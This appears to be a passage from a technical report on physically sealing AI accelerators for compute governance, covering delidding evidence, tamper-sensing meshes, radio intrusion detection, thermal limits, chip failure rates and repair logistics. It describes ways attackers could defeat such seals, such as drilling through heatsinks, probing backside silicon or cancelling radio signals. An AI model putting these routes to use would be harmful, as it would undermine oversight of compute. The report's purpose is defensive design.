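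The 2023 conversions show that workers can take large GPU packages off their boards and get them running on others, thousands of times over. A seal that protected only the top of the package would not reveal such a transfer. O'Gara and colleagues cite the conversions as an example of how an attacker can exploit the connections between parts without breaching the chip itself. Gaming GPUs of this kind have no lid, so the conversions do not show how hard a lid is to remove.

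They suggest two countermeasures. One is to mount components so that it is obvious if someone has taken them apart and put them back together. The other is component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and stop working if the combination is new. Pairing would also block an honest repairer who replaced a faulty part, unless someone with authority could approve the new combination. Many accelerators seem to need repair within five years, so a pairing scheme would need an approval procedure from the start.

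### What an inspector can infer from a lid

An ordinary lid on a consumer processor is a weak barrier. Practiced people can remove it with a tool that costs less than $100, and the chips still work often enough afterward that they sell them with the lids off. Removing the lid exposes the back of the silicon, where an attack on a governance mechanism would start. To defeat the mechanism, the attacker still has to extract a key or alter a circuit, which may take a well-equipped laboratory.

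The risk of breaking chips protects against large-scale alteration better than it protects a secret that can be taken from a single chip. A company that planned to alter 10,000 accelerators and keep using them could not accept losing three chips for every one that survived, as Hartung did at first. Someone who needed only one open chip, to study the design or copy the key inside it, could easily accept that loss rate.

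Finding a lid in place does not prove that it was never removed. Linus Tech Tips glued on a new one with a purpose-made tool, and the processor ran faster than before. None of these testers was trying to hide the work, and a careful inspector might notice fresh adhesive or disturbed solder under a microscope or in an X-ray image. There seems to be no published test of how often such an inspection would succeed. By O'Gara and colleagues' definition, tamper evidence has to be quick and cheap to check. An ordinary lid does not meet that standard, because a glance would not reliably show that it had been removed.

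A missing lid is also weak evidence of bad intent if honest operators remove lids for cooling. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 operators tamper with their chips and remove the lids to do it, while 99 of the 990 honest operators remove lids to save power. An inspector would find missing lids at 109 operators, of whom only 10, or about 9 percent, had tampered.

The numbers are invented, but they show that the value of the evidence depends on how often honest owners remove lids, which a rule could change. If only authorized technicians were allowed to remove lids, and one honest operator in 1,000 broke the rule, about nine in ten unauthorized removals would be tampering. Operators would have to wait for a technician or give up the cooling gain. For accelerators that ship without lids, such as the H100, the rule would have to cover removing the cold plate instead.

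### How far the lesson carries to accelerators

Consumer processors are small and fairly simple. A Ryzen package measures 40 millimeters on each side and holds two or three dies, with no memory stacks. AMD's MI300X package has about three and a half times the area, many more dies, and memory stacks. Removing a lid that keeps a large package flat changes the forces on every joint underneath, so a chip could still work after the removal and then fail months later from bending as it heats and cools.

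Intel's Arrow Lake desktop processors combine several dies on a silicon base, so they give a hint of how complexity affects lid removal. Nomad76 reports in *Thermal Grizzly Launches the Intel 1851 Delid-Die-Mate Heater V1* that they are riskier to delid than older Intel chips, probably for structural reasons. Thermal Grizzly still sells two of them without lids, under the same guarantee, so the higher risk was not enough to stop a business from delidding them routinely.

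Rubin's fragile bridges and its memory stacks make its lid much harder to remove, but the graphene reportedly under the lid could make removal easier. If the graphene does not bond to the silicon as solder does, it should pull on the die less when the lid comes away. Nobody has published results from an attempt, so it is not clear which effect would be larger.

All of the lids in these reports were also passive pieces of metal. Hobbyists could work slowly, apply heat and try again on another chip because nothing under the lid was monitoring them. Their success is therefore very weak evidence about how well a lid would work if it had sensors that could erase a key at the first disturbance. It does show that the sensors would have to provide the protection, since the metal and glue would not.

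A fairly small experiment, on about 60 lidded accelerators, could settle much of this. If skilled technicians delidded them all without breaking any, that would show with 95 percent confidence that they break fewer than one in 20. Reuters' price for a B200 server in China works out at about $52,000 per GPU, so 60 would cost about $3 million. GPUs retired for unrelated faults would be much cheaper, and could be used if their bridges and memory still worked. The delidded GPUs would then have to run under load for months to reveal damage that a quick test would miss.

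To find out whether refitting leaves traces, the technicians could put lids back on half of the chips and mix them with untouched ones. Inspectors who did not know which were which would try to sort them, first by eye and then with X-ray or ultrasound equipment. If cloud operators go ahead with delidded Rubins, their failure records would show how well delidded chips survive, across far more chips than any laboratory could afford. The operators would have to be willing to publish those records.

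## What sealed security modules and sensing enclosures have achieved

Engineers have built sealed computers for decades, mostly to guard cryptographic keys. The sealed products now on sale give off far less heat than an accelerator. Other designs would let more heat out, but they exist mainly as patents and laboratory prototypes.

### Security modules wrapped in film

A hardware security module (HSM) is a sealed computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. Banks use HSMs to check card PINs and protect payments. In a common high-security design, the maker wraps the circuit board in a tamper-sensing mesh and covers it with potting compound, a resin that sets hard. A circuit inside continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, as Petrie and Aarne describe, and erases the keys if the reading changes. The resin sticks to the mesh, so peeling the mesh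 back is likely to tear its conductors. A battery keeps the sensors running when the module has no outside power.

The resin and the polyimide film are both thermal insulators. Ordinary epoxy and polyurethane resins conduct heat about as poorly as the film, at around 0.2 W/m·K, and the resin layer is much thicker, often 50 times or more.

An HSM can tolerate this because it uses so little power. IBM's 4770, which the company describes as its latest and fastest HSM card, draws at most 23.44 watts according to its data sheet, about a hundredth of Rubin's 2,400. The card needs air at 5 to 40°C moving over the sealed module at 300 feet per minute or more. According to the card's security policy (IBM, 2023), the module holds itself in reset above about 83°C.

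Air at 40°C therefore allows a rise of 43 K, close to Rubin's 50 K. But the IBM card dissipates only 23.44 watts, so the thermal resistance of the whole path from the sensor to the air can be as high as 1.8 K/W, nearly 90 times Rubin's 0.021 K/W.

The formula for a single layer shows the same gap. If all the card's heat leaves through a 60 cm² cover, about half the face of a card this size, the heat flux is 0.39 watts per square centimeter. At that flux, 25 micrometers of plain polyimide raises the temperature by 0.8 K, compared with 310 K on Rubin. Even if all the heat crossed the film within 4 cm² directly above a chip, the rise would be only about 12 K.

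Two millimeters of ordinary resin over the same 60 cm² would add 39 K, nearly the whole temperature budget. The same thickness of resin with a heat-conducting filler, at 1 W/m·K, would add 8 K. Over Rubin's compute dies, the filled resin would add 3,000 K, so potting over the dies is not feasible.

A film could still carry an accelerator's heat if the heat spread out first. Over 1,000 cm², a square about 32 centimeters a side, Rubin's flux would fall to 2.4 watts per square centimeter and the plain film would add 5 K. Solid metal could not spread heat that far from a 16 cm² source without a large temperature drop across the metal, so the designer would need a vapor chamber or a liquid loop inside the seal.

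### Temperature as a tamper signal

The 4770 treats extreme temperatures as attacks, destroying its keys and permanently disabling itself above about 90°C or below about −38°C. A temperature that changes too fast can have the same effect. The erasure takes less than a millisecond. The module guards against cold because freezing memory can preserve its contents after the power is cut, which would give an attacker time to read them.

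These limits would not suit an accelerator. Frore assumes that Rubin's transistors may reach 95°C in normal use, so a sensor on the die with IBM's upper limit would wipe the keys of a healthy chip. The die can also heat up by tens of degrees when a job starts. The designer could place the sensors somewhere cooler or set wider limits, but wider limits would give an attacker more freedom to heat or cool the chip.

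The sensors also affect shipping. IBM ships the card in a thermally insulated box with gel packs and warns that conditions outside the specified range can disable it permanently. Accelerators with similar sensors would need the same care from the factory onward, including when they are shipped as whole racks.

### How strong the existing modules are

The US government certifies these modules under FIPS 140, a standard with four levels. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Anti-Tamper Radio* that from Level 3 upward, a device must detect physical attacks and erase its secrets. They cite a Level 3 module from Amazon with a hard metal case, a removable cover and a switch that triggers the erasure. A cover switch puts nothing between the chip and its cooler, but an attacker who drills through the metal may never trigger it. IBM's 4767, a predecessor of the 4770, reached Level 4 with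 a mesh and with voltage and temperature sensors.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the Level 4 rating, all from IBM or Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, although someone had broken an older IBM coprocessor. Neither company publishes much about its defenses, so the lack of known breaks is weaker evidence of security than it would be for an open design. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate the cost per device.

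The certificates also expire. NIST's *Certificate #4558* covers the 4770 under FIPS 140-2, an older version of the standard, and lists a sunset date of September 21, 2026.

### A sealed server with its computer switched off

Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 looks closer to what an AI data center would need, because it encloses a general-purpose server. The company's *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* describes a metal box with an inner enclosure that can hold any one of several dozen server motherboards. The boards have 2 to 16 processor cores, up to four memory sticks and up to five solid-state drives. A secure microcontroller called the Security Anchor monitors voltage, temperature and a sensing membrane, and erases its keys if it detects tampering. All connections pass through two ribbon cables.

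However, the Level 4 certificate does not cover the computer, which the policy requires to stay off. If the computer is switched on, the certificate becomes permanently invalid. The device records this in an irreversible setting and turns a status light blue.

The certification testers therefore did not have to judge whether the enclosure still works around a hot, running server. Compact server boards of this class typically have processors that draw about 10 to 100 watts. If the box cools one of the larger ones, it removes several times as much heat as IBM's card, but less than a tenth of what Rubin produces.

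HashiCorp's partner page *Private Machines* advertises another version of the ENFORCER, the SRX1, as a Level 4 certified server ready for cloud use. This is marketing text, and the R1's policy shows why a buyer should check which parts a certificate covers and whether those parts were running. A successor, the ENFORCER R2, was waiting for review under the newer FIPS 140-3 standard in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

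### A heatsink that passes through the seal

A designer can also cut a hole in the film to let heat out. The patent *Heat dissipation for a chip protected by an anti-tamper background* (Klum, Fairchild and colleagues, 2015) describes such a design. A sensing film covers the electronics on a circuit board, with an opening above the hot chip about the size of the chip's upper surface. Part of the heatsink extends down through the opening and presses on the chip through a thermal interface material, while the fins remain outside the film.

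The seal adds no layer above the chip, so heat still passes through one interface into solid metal and out to the air. By the formula, the seal therefore adds no temperature rise. The patent gives no figures for power, temperature or thermal resistance, and it reports no tests of the cooling or the security. At least one accelerator, the TPUv4, would have enough room for this geometry, because its cold plate already has a pedestal that reaches down to bare silicon.

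Klum and colleagues rely on several measures to protect the opening:

- The edge of the film is at most 5 millimeters from the chip's surface, which leaves little space for a tool.
- The film is attached to the heatsink, and both are attached to one half of the housing, so lifting the heatsink also lifts the film.
- A pressure switch or light sensor on the board detects the separation, and the electronics erase the protected memory.
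- A second sensing layer inside the circuit board guards the chip from below.

These measures should catch someone who takes the device apart. They work less well against someone who drills straight down through the heatsink, because the drill can reach the chip without cutting the film. On a flip-chip package, the drill would reach the back of the silicon. Staat and colleagues cite 2013 research in which Helfmeier and colleagues got around chips' tamper detection by probing from that side.

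On a liquid-cooled accelerator, the metal above the chip would be a cold plate full of coolant. Drilling through it would cause a leak, which pressure or flow sensors might detect. An attacker could drain the loop first, so the sensors would have to flag a loss of coolant as tampering even while the machine was off. Ordinary maintenance would then also trigger them, unless someone could authorize the work.

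### Sensing intrusion by radio

A radio system can monitor the space around the chip, which leaves the chip's surface free. In Staat and colleagues' design, one antenna inside a metal case transmits and another receives. The signal bounces off everything in the case, so the received pattern depends on where each object is. Inserting a probe or moving a cable changes the pattern.

The system records a reference pattern while the case is intact, then compares each new measurement with it. For each frequency, the comparison uses this formula:

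deviation = 1 − 2ab ÷ (a² + b²)

Here *a* is the current signal strength and *b* is the reference. The deviation is 0 if the two are equal and approaches 1 as they diverge. A signal that doubles in strength gives 0.2, whether it was strong or weak to begin with, so the strongest frequencies do not outweigh the others. The system averages the deviations over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

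Staat and colleagues tested this with a robot that lowered metal needles through holes drilled in the lid of a case. Each measurement of the signal covered 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and took a quarter of a second. In an empty aluminum box, the system detected needles 0.1 millimeters thick once they were at least 16 millimeters deep. A motherboard or a sheet of radio-absorbing material in the box made needles harder to detect, but the system could still detect a 0.3-millimeter needle inserted 45 millimeters.

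They then tested the system for ten days on a working Dell server, 9 centimeters high, whose processors alternated between idle and full load, changing their temperature by more than 20°C. The system detected 114 to 116 of 117 insertions of a 1-millimeter-thick needle to a depth of 40 millimeters, with no false alarms. Radio chips costing less than $5 detected 90 to 108.

The server's internal layout left 170 positions where a needle could go in. The detection rate of 97 to 99 percent applies to 117 of them, about two thirds, all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. Staat and colleagues write that covering the rest would take more antennas. The system was also less sensitive near the walls of the case, so they expect that the underside of the motherboard would be hard to protect. They did not test plastic probes carrying a very thin wire, which would disturb the radio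 signal less than solid metal.

This approach suits air cooling because a panel with many small holes could let air through and still contain the signal. The signal's wavelengths were 3 to 14 centimeters, and the 2.5-millimeter needle holes had a negligible effect on the shielding. An authorized technician could also open the case, close it and record a new reference, which is impossible with a glued mesh.

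### What fans do to the signal

Moving fan blades also change the reflections. When the fans in the Dell server started, the radio pattern shifted sharply, then stayed fairly stable. To handle the remaining variation, Staat and colleagues took 300 measurements during normal operation and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most.

That method needs a wide range of frequencies, many of which regulators reserve for other uses. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to use a narrower range. The researchers installed a flat panel of 64 small reflectors in a working desktop computer. Each reflector can switch between two states, which changes how radio waves travel inside the case. A robot inserted a needle 0.3 millimeters thick to a depth of 20 millimeters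 at 250 positions.

The system missed none of the insertions when it used a frequency range of 7 gigahertz. With a range of only 20 megahertz, it missed 77 percent at one of the frequencies tested, though better reflector settings improved the narrow-range results considerably. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues then switched on a fan and compared random settings with settings chosen to cancel the fan's effect.

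| Reflector settings | Fan | Alarm threshold | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | Reset with fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Chosen to cancel the fan | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 25% |
| Chosen to cancel the fan | On | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Chosen to cancel the fan | On | Reset with fan on | 0% | 23% |

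With random settings, the fan caused the system to either raise constant false alarms or miss three quarters of the needles. The chosen settings restored nearly all of the lost performance. But the system still missed more than a fifth of insertions, so it would not stop an attacker who can practice on an identical machine and learn where insertions go undetected.

The reflectors also help against an attacker who transmits a signal to cancel the change the needle causes. If the system keeps switching to secret random settings, the attacker can't know which signal to send. In a simulation with a frequency range of 320 megahertz, the attacker escaped detection less than 10 percent of the time.

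Both teams got the zeros in the false-alarm column by setting the threshold so that none of their measurements of the intact machine would trigger it. This guarantees zero false alarms on those measurements, but an operator would need to know how the system behaves over the following months and years.

A data center with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If each had one false alarm every five years, the site would have about seven a day. Staat and colleagues ran one server for ten days. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was no higher than one false alarm per server every five years, a developer would have to run 180 servers for a month without a false alarm.

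Liquid-cooled racks would remove part of the problem, since the Rubin generation has no fans. They might also create a new problem, because water absorbs radio waves at these frequencies and coolant moves through hoses that may not be metal. A cold plate covering a whole board would also block radio waves from reaching large areas. Neither team tested liquid cooling or reported how much power its computer drew, so the experiments do not establish a limit on heat.

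Some researchers have looked for signs of tampering in a chip's own electrical behavior. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mosavirik and colleagues that measured the impedance of the network supplying power to a programmable chip. The measurements could reveal that someone had polished the chip's package, as an attacker might do to reach the silicon. Such a sensor would not block heat from leaving the chip. On an accelerator, it would have to work despite far larger, constantly changing currents.

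### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann proposed a module whose protective mesh rotates around the electronics, at more than 500 revolutions per minute according to Staat and colleagues. At that rate, a mesh 10 centimeters from the axis moves at about 5 meters per second. An attacker has to work through the moving mesh or stop it, and a motion sensor on the mesh can detect a change in speed.

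Rotating the mesh helps with cooling because the mesh can then have gaps that let air through. Each part of it passes the same spot more than eight times a second, so the gaps don't leave a fixed hole for a tool. The chip inside can have an ordinary heatsink with no film on it.

The design would be awkward in an AI rack. Power cables, network links and any coolant hoses would have to enter along the axis, where the mesh does not sweep past them, and that entrance would need its own protection. The spinning drum would also take up space that operators now pack densely with boards. The bearings and motor would have to run continuously for years, because a motor failure would register as an attack. The design seems more practical for protecting a single small board that holds keys than a tray of accelerators.

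### Films that produce their own key

Vincent Immler and colleagues developed a cover that needs no battery because its own structure is the source of its cryptographic key, which makes it a physical unclonable function (PUF). According to Staat and colleagues, the cover encloses a circuit board and contains a mesh whose capacitances vary slightly from one cover to the next. The device measures these capacitances and calculates the key from them. Drilling through the cover changes the capacitances, so the device can no longer produce the right key.

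The cover can protect stored data with no power at all, which would suit accelerators that spend weeks in transit or in a warehouse. Petrie and Aarne point out several limits:

- Producing the key may take seconds, while some attacks call for a response within milliseconds, so the cover may still need active sensors when the device is running.
- Once the device has calculated the key, the key passes through wires and registers that an attacker might be able to probe.
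- Losing the key disables an accelerator only if the key unlocks something that the accelerator needs, such as its firmware. A single leaked copy of that firmware could then unlock every device.

The cover has the same thermal problem as IBM's film if heat has to pass through it. Its capacitances must also yield the same key at every normal temperature. An accelerator's cover might be at room temperature when the machine starts and tens of degrees hotter an hour later. The device would have to correct for that drift without correcting for the small change that a fine drill makes.

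Tuyls and colleagues proposed a smaller version in 2006, a protective coating applied to the chip. On a flip-chip accelerator, heat would have to pass through any coating on the exposed back of the die, so a plastic one would have to be less than half a micrometer thick. Staat and colleagues note that covers that derive a key are hard to extend from a circuit board to a whole system.

Of these designs, only IBM's card has both a published power rating and a certificate that covers the working electronics. It draws 23.44 watts. Companies such as TamperSec are now building enclosures specifically for AI hardware. To show that such an enclosure works, a developer would need to run accelerators inside it at full power for months and publish the chip temperatures, the false alarms and the attacks it detected.

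## How often sealed accelerators would have to be opened

Accelerators break down, and a technician who opens a sealed one to repair it breaks the same seal an attacker would. The more often legitimate maintenance breaks seals, the more sealing costs and the less an inspector can infer from a broken seal. Operators of large clusters have published figures on how often chips fail, but much less about what technicians then do to them.

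### What servicing involves

Many faults don't require a technician to go near the chip. In the fleet that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, software takes an unhealthy server out of use and tries to repair it by rebooting it, power-cycling it or handing it to the vendor, depending on the fault. A repaired server must pass a test lasting 2 to 2.5 hours before it runs jobs again.

To replace a part, technicians usually start by pulling out a whole tray. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, according to Lenovo Press. An essay by Manish AI describes coolant flowing from the cold plates through pipes in the tray to the rack's pipes. The two sets of pipes meet at quick disconnects, couplings with valves that close as they separate, so technicians can remove a tray without draining the rack or unbolting the cold plates from the chips.

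Detaching a cold plate is more intrusive. The technician unscrews the plate, lifts it off, cleans away the old interface material, applies a new layer, then refits the plate and tightens the screws evenly. This exposes the silicon on a bare-die package but only the lid on a lidded one, where a sensor built under the lid could survive the work. In Rubin's main rack, one cold-plate assembly covers a whole board, so replacing a faulty memory module could disturb two working GPUs.

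| Task | Disturbs the chip face? | Opens a sealed tray? |
|---|---|---|
| Reboot, reset or power cycle | No | No |
| Replace a pump unit or filter outside the rack | No | No |
| Swap a whole tray | No | No |
| Flush a clogged cold plate through the tray's couplings | No | No |
| Fix a leaking hose inside the tray | Usually not | Yes |
| Replace a cold plate or renew the interface material | Yes | Yes |
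| Replace one GPU | Yes, unless chip and plate come out together | Yes |

Google's practice shows that much cooling maintenance can happen away from the chip. Padilla and Iyengar describe coolant racks with six pumping units, one of them redundant, so a technician can disconnect one while the others keep running. Google also filters the coolant and monitors it for leaks, corrosion and biological growth. This should reduce how many cold plates have to be removed, because debris and growth can clog their narrow channels.

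Padilla and Iyengar report that the liquid-cooled fleet has had 99.999 percent uptime since 2020, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. This is good evidence that liquid cooling can run reliably at scale, but it does not show how often the chips themselves fail. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines Delta, a university system with 1,168 GPUs. Its GPU servers were available 99.5 percent of the time, so each was down for about seven minutes a day on average. This downtime does not show how often servers needed repair either, since one server was out of service for 23 hours and needed only a reboot.

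### How often chips fail

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, reports 13 GPU hardware failures in 55 days among 504 Nvidia B200s that trained a language model in late 2025. That is equivalent to 17 percent of the GPUs a year. Error codes identified ten of the failures, and the listed remedy for every code was to restart the job, reset the GPU or reboot the server. The paper describes the replacement of only one GPU, which had remapped 254 faulty rows of memory before its server stopped detecting it. One replacement in 55 days is a rate of 1.3 percent a year, but with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 7 percent.

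Meta has published a much larger record. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Of 678 interruptions, 155 came from GPU memory and 50 from faulty GPU compute. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual, those 205 interruptions amount to about 3 percent of GPUs a year. Another 122 came from PCIe devices inside the servers, some of them GPUs and others drives. Counting all 122 as GPU failures would raise the rate to about 5 percent.

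The usual baseline is older. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, in which Meta attributed 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to their memory. The annual rate is:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9 percent

Meta attributes 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and reports this share as 30.1 percent, but 148 is 35.3 percent of 419. The counts in its table add up to 419, so the percentage is probably wrong.

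The 9 percent figure is best treated as an upper bound on replacements, because an interrupted job does not always mean a dead chip. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting resolved 73 percent. Those figures include failures unrelated to the GPU, so they cannot simply be subtracted from Meta's. GPUs can also swap faulty rows of memory for spare ones. Cui and colleagues write that Delta's engineers replace GPUs on which this repeatedly fails.

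Some sources suggest higher rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as having hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates are per server with eight GPUs, they amount to 3 to 8 percent per GPU a year, including faults in other parts. The industry estimate that a GPU in China lasts two to five years before it needs repair implies a far higher rate, but it comes from a trade that deals mostly with broken chips.

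Failure rates also change over time. On one of Meta's older research clusters, failures from all causes ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days over 11 months, according to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024). *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster where the daily hardware failure rate fell from 2 percent to 0.1 percent as engineers dealt with recurring faults. A manufacturer that sealed its accelerators only after weeks of hard testing could avoid opening many of them for early faults.

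### Failures per enclosure

The expected number of failures in an enclosure is the number of chips multiplied by the failure rate. The table uses failure rates of 9 percent from the Llama 3 record, 3 percent from Meta's newer record, and 1 percent as a rough low estimate based on Lablup's single replacement.

| Chips in the enclosure | Failures a year at 1% | At 3% | At 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
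| 4 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.7 |
| 72 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 6.5 |

If a sealed enclosure holds only one chip and that chip fails, the owner can discard both without opening the seal. At the 9 percent annual failure rate, about half of enclosures with eight chips would have at least one failure within a year. An enclosure with 72 chips would have one every eight weeks at that rate, or about every 17 months at 1 percent.

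Real failures are less evenly spread. One of Lablup's 63 servers had three of the ten failures that error codes identified, and another had two on the same day. Some enclosures would therefore have to be opened repeatedly while most stayed closed.

Larger enclosures also contain more parts that break. A GB300 tray has room for eight solid-state drives, and drives caused 30 of the interruptions in Meta's newer record. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) found that the copper backplane connecting the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack was still not very reliable after extensive testing. A designer would want to leave as many of these parts as possible outside the seal.

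### Spare chips inside the seal

Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody can open once it is closed. They suggest including spare accelerators, much as solid-state drives include spare memory. They cite an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that an accelerator generation stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. An enclosure bought just before that launch might therefore need enough spares to last about four years, and one bought earlier would need enough to last longer.

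Suppose the owner wants a 95 percent chance of still having 72 working GPUs after four years, and the spares fail independently at the same rate as the rest. The enclosure would need 78 GPUs (8 percent extra) at a failure rate of 1 percent a year, 87 (21 percent extra) at 3 percent, and 115 (60 percent extra) at 9 percent. Only the 8 percent increase is within Petrie and Aarne's most generous limit on added cost, 20 percent, so permanently sealed racks look practical only if very few chips fail permanently.

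The owner could instead leave failed GPUs unreplaced. At a failure rate of 3 percent a year, the enclosure would lose 11 percent of its GPUs by the end of four years, but on average only about 6 percent would be out of service over the period. This is cheaper than installing 15 spares, if the software can work around the failed GPUs.

That is difficult in training, where large groups of GPUs work in lockstep. In *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) calculate that if 0.1 percent of GPUs are down and each group has 64, only 94 percent of the fleet is usable, because one failed GPU idles the other 63. A job that uses 32,000 GPUs would need about 2,500 spares to cover this. They propose software that lets a group continue with, say, 62 GPUs. In simulation, training slowed by at most about 3 percent, or by less than 1 percent if the working GPUs drew extra power.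 The extra power would need thermal margin, which a seal over the chips might already have used up.

The network also affects how easily a spare can take over from a failed chip. Petrie and Aarne note that this is easier in the NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in the grid layout of Google's TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

Unsealed clusters also keep spares, so only part of this expense would be new. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for every 60 in use. Cui and colleagues project that a large system with Delta's availability would need 5 to 20 percent more capacity than its jobs use, which would cost over $1 million a month in their example. Most of the extra capacity fills in for servers waiting for a reset or reboot, and a sealed accelerator could be reset or rebooted without being opened.

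### Opening and resealing

A trusted inspector could instead supervise each repair and reseal the enclosure. At a failure rate of 3 percent a year, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have 3,000 failures, or about eight a day. If each supervised repair took half a working day, the site would need four inspectors on duty every day of the year. At 9 percent, it would need about 12.

Repairs can wait if the software tolerates dead GPUs. The same site has about 1,400 racks of 72 GPUs, so opening each rack once a year would take fewer than four visits a day. At the 3 percent rate, each rack would need about two GPUs replaced per visit. But every opening gives an attacker a chance to reach the hardware, so the inspector has to watch closely enough to prevent this.

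Administrative errors can also keep repaired hardware out of service. After a hardware replacement on Lablup's cluster, the GPU licenses were not renewed, so the repaired servers could not rejoin and attempts to restart a 60-server job failed for hours. The operators fixed this by switching to a license that can move between machines. A sealed accelerator would need new keys or a new authorization after each repair, and a slow regulator could leave working hardware idle.

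### Replacing the whole unit

The simplest policy is to discard an enclosure when any chip in it fails, but this wastes the healthy chips. Patel and Nishball put the price of a GB200 NVL72 rack at $3.1 million, or about $43,000 per GPU. If the site sealed its GPUs in trays of four and threw away each tray at the first failure, 3,000 failures a year would waste 9,000 working GPUs. That is about $390 million a year, or 9 percent of what the hardware cost. The policy would be impractical for whole racks, since the average rack would have two failures a year.

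Repairing failed trays at a depot could recover most of this value. The operator would replace the failed tray with a sealed spare and send the old one to the manufacturer, which would open it under supervision, replace the dead GPU and seal it again. If the round trip took 30 days, about 250 of the site's 25,000 trays would be away at any time. The operator would need about 1 percent more trays, or 3 percent at the higher failure rate, and would also have to pay for shipping and labor.

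On these assumptions, exchanging sealed trays costs much less than building spares into a rack or discarding trays, and inspectors would work at a few depots instead of at every data center. But shipping the trays adds some logistical problems. Padilla and Iyengar say the industry needs to decide whether to ship liquid-cooled equipment wet or dry, and needs tools to purge and dry it. An attacker might also intercept a tray, so its sensors would have to keep working in transit.

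### False alarms across a fleet

A sensor can also go off when nothing has happened. If each of 100,000 chips had its own sensor and one in 1,000 sensors raised a false alarm each year, the site would have 100 false alarms a year, or about two a week. If one in 100 did, the site would have nearly three a day.

An alarm from a tamper-evident seal would require an inspection, but one from a tamper-responsive seal could destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways for an accelerator to disable itself permanently, such as discharging capacitors through critical circuits. At $43,000 per GPU, disabling chips this way would destroy $4.3 million of hardware a year at the lower rate and $43 million at the higher rate. A large operator could probably absorb the lower figure, which is 0.1 percent of what the fleet cost.

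If 72 GPUs shared one sensor with the same false-alarm rate, the site would lose the same number of GPUs on average, but in batches worth $3.1 million. One disturbance might also trigger many sensors. One of the eight system-wide outages on Delta followed a tornado that made the power supply fluctuate. False alarms from voltage sensors during such an event could disable thousands of accelerators at once, even if the average false-alarm rate were low.

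### The missing count of cold-plate removals

How often a seal on the chip face would have to be opened depends on how often cold plates are removed, but the published records count interrupted jobs. Google's account of its cooling lists preventive maintenance but gives no figure for cold plate removals, and other operators do not publish one either.

The nearest substitute is the number of interruptions that Meta attributes to a GPU's thermal interface or temperature sensor. There were six in the Llama 3 record, or about one a year for every 400 GPUs, and only one of the 678 interruptions in the newer record. These counts are encouragingly low, but they may miss some repairs, because an aging interface usually makes a chip run hotter and slower before it stops a job, and a technician might renew the material before that happens. Meta's Llama 3 servers were also air-cooled, so their record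 does not cover leaking or clogged cold plates.

The missing removal rate could greatly change the cost of a seal. If technicians remove one cold plate in 1,000 each year, a site with 100,000 bare-die accelerators would have to reseal 100 of them a year. If they remove one in ten, it would have to reseal 10,000, which is more than all the GPU failures it would have at the Llama 3 rate. An operator of a large liquid-cooled fleet could settle the question by publishing how many cold plates it removes per 1,000 accelerators each year, with the reason for each removal.

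## Proposed places for the seal, from the chip face to the rack

How much cold-plate removals matter depends on where the seal is. Petrie and Aarne reduce the choice to two positions. The seal can lie between the chip and the cold plate, where all the heat has to cross it, or it can surround both, so that only the coolant or air has to pass through it. A surrounding seal can range from a box around one chip to a locked data center. Most of these designs have not been built.

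### A conductive layer on the die

A sensing layer directly on the die would have to be a thin sheet of silicon with fine wires in it, because plastic film would overheat the chip. A separate sheet would make a Rubin about 8 K hotter, mostly because of the extra joint. A bonded sheet might add only a degree or two and would stay in place when a technician removed the cold plate.

This layer protects the surface where an attack would start, and it stays on the chip when the chip is moved. If the packaging plant fits it, it protects the chip before a server builder, customer or smuggler receives it. Petrie and Aarne add that to alter circuits under a chip-scale seal, an attacker would probably need advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale.

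The layer has no holes, but it covers only one side of the chip. Power and data enter from below, and an attacker can tap those connections without touching the seal. The smaller the seal, the more traffic crosses it, and ideally the chip would encrypt all of that traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate what this would take on an H100, as a share of the chip's computing power:

- about 0.5 percent for the PCIe link to the rest of the server
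- about 3 percent for NVLink, which connects the GPU to other GPUs
- about 11 percent for the link to its own memory stacks

A layer over only the compute die leaves the memory outside, so it could need all three. A layer over the whole package encloses the memory stacks too, but makes them harder to cool. Dedicated encryption circuits might use less power than these estimates suggest, but encryption could still reduce performance about as much as the heat does.

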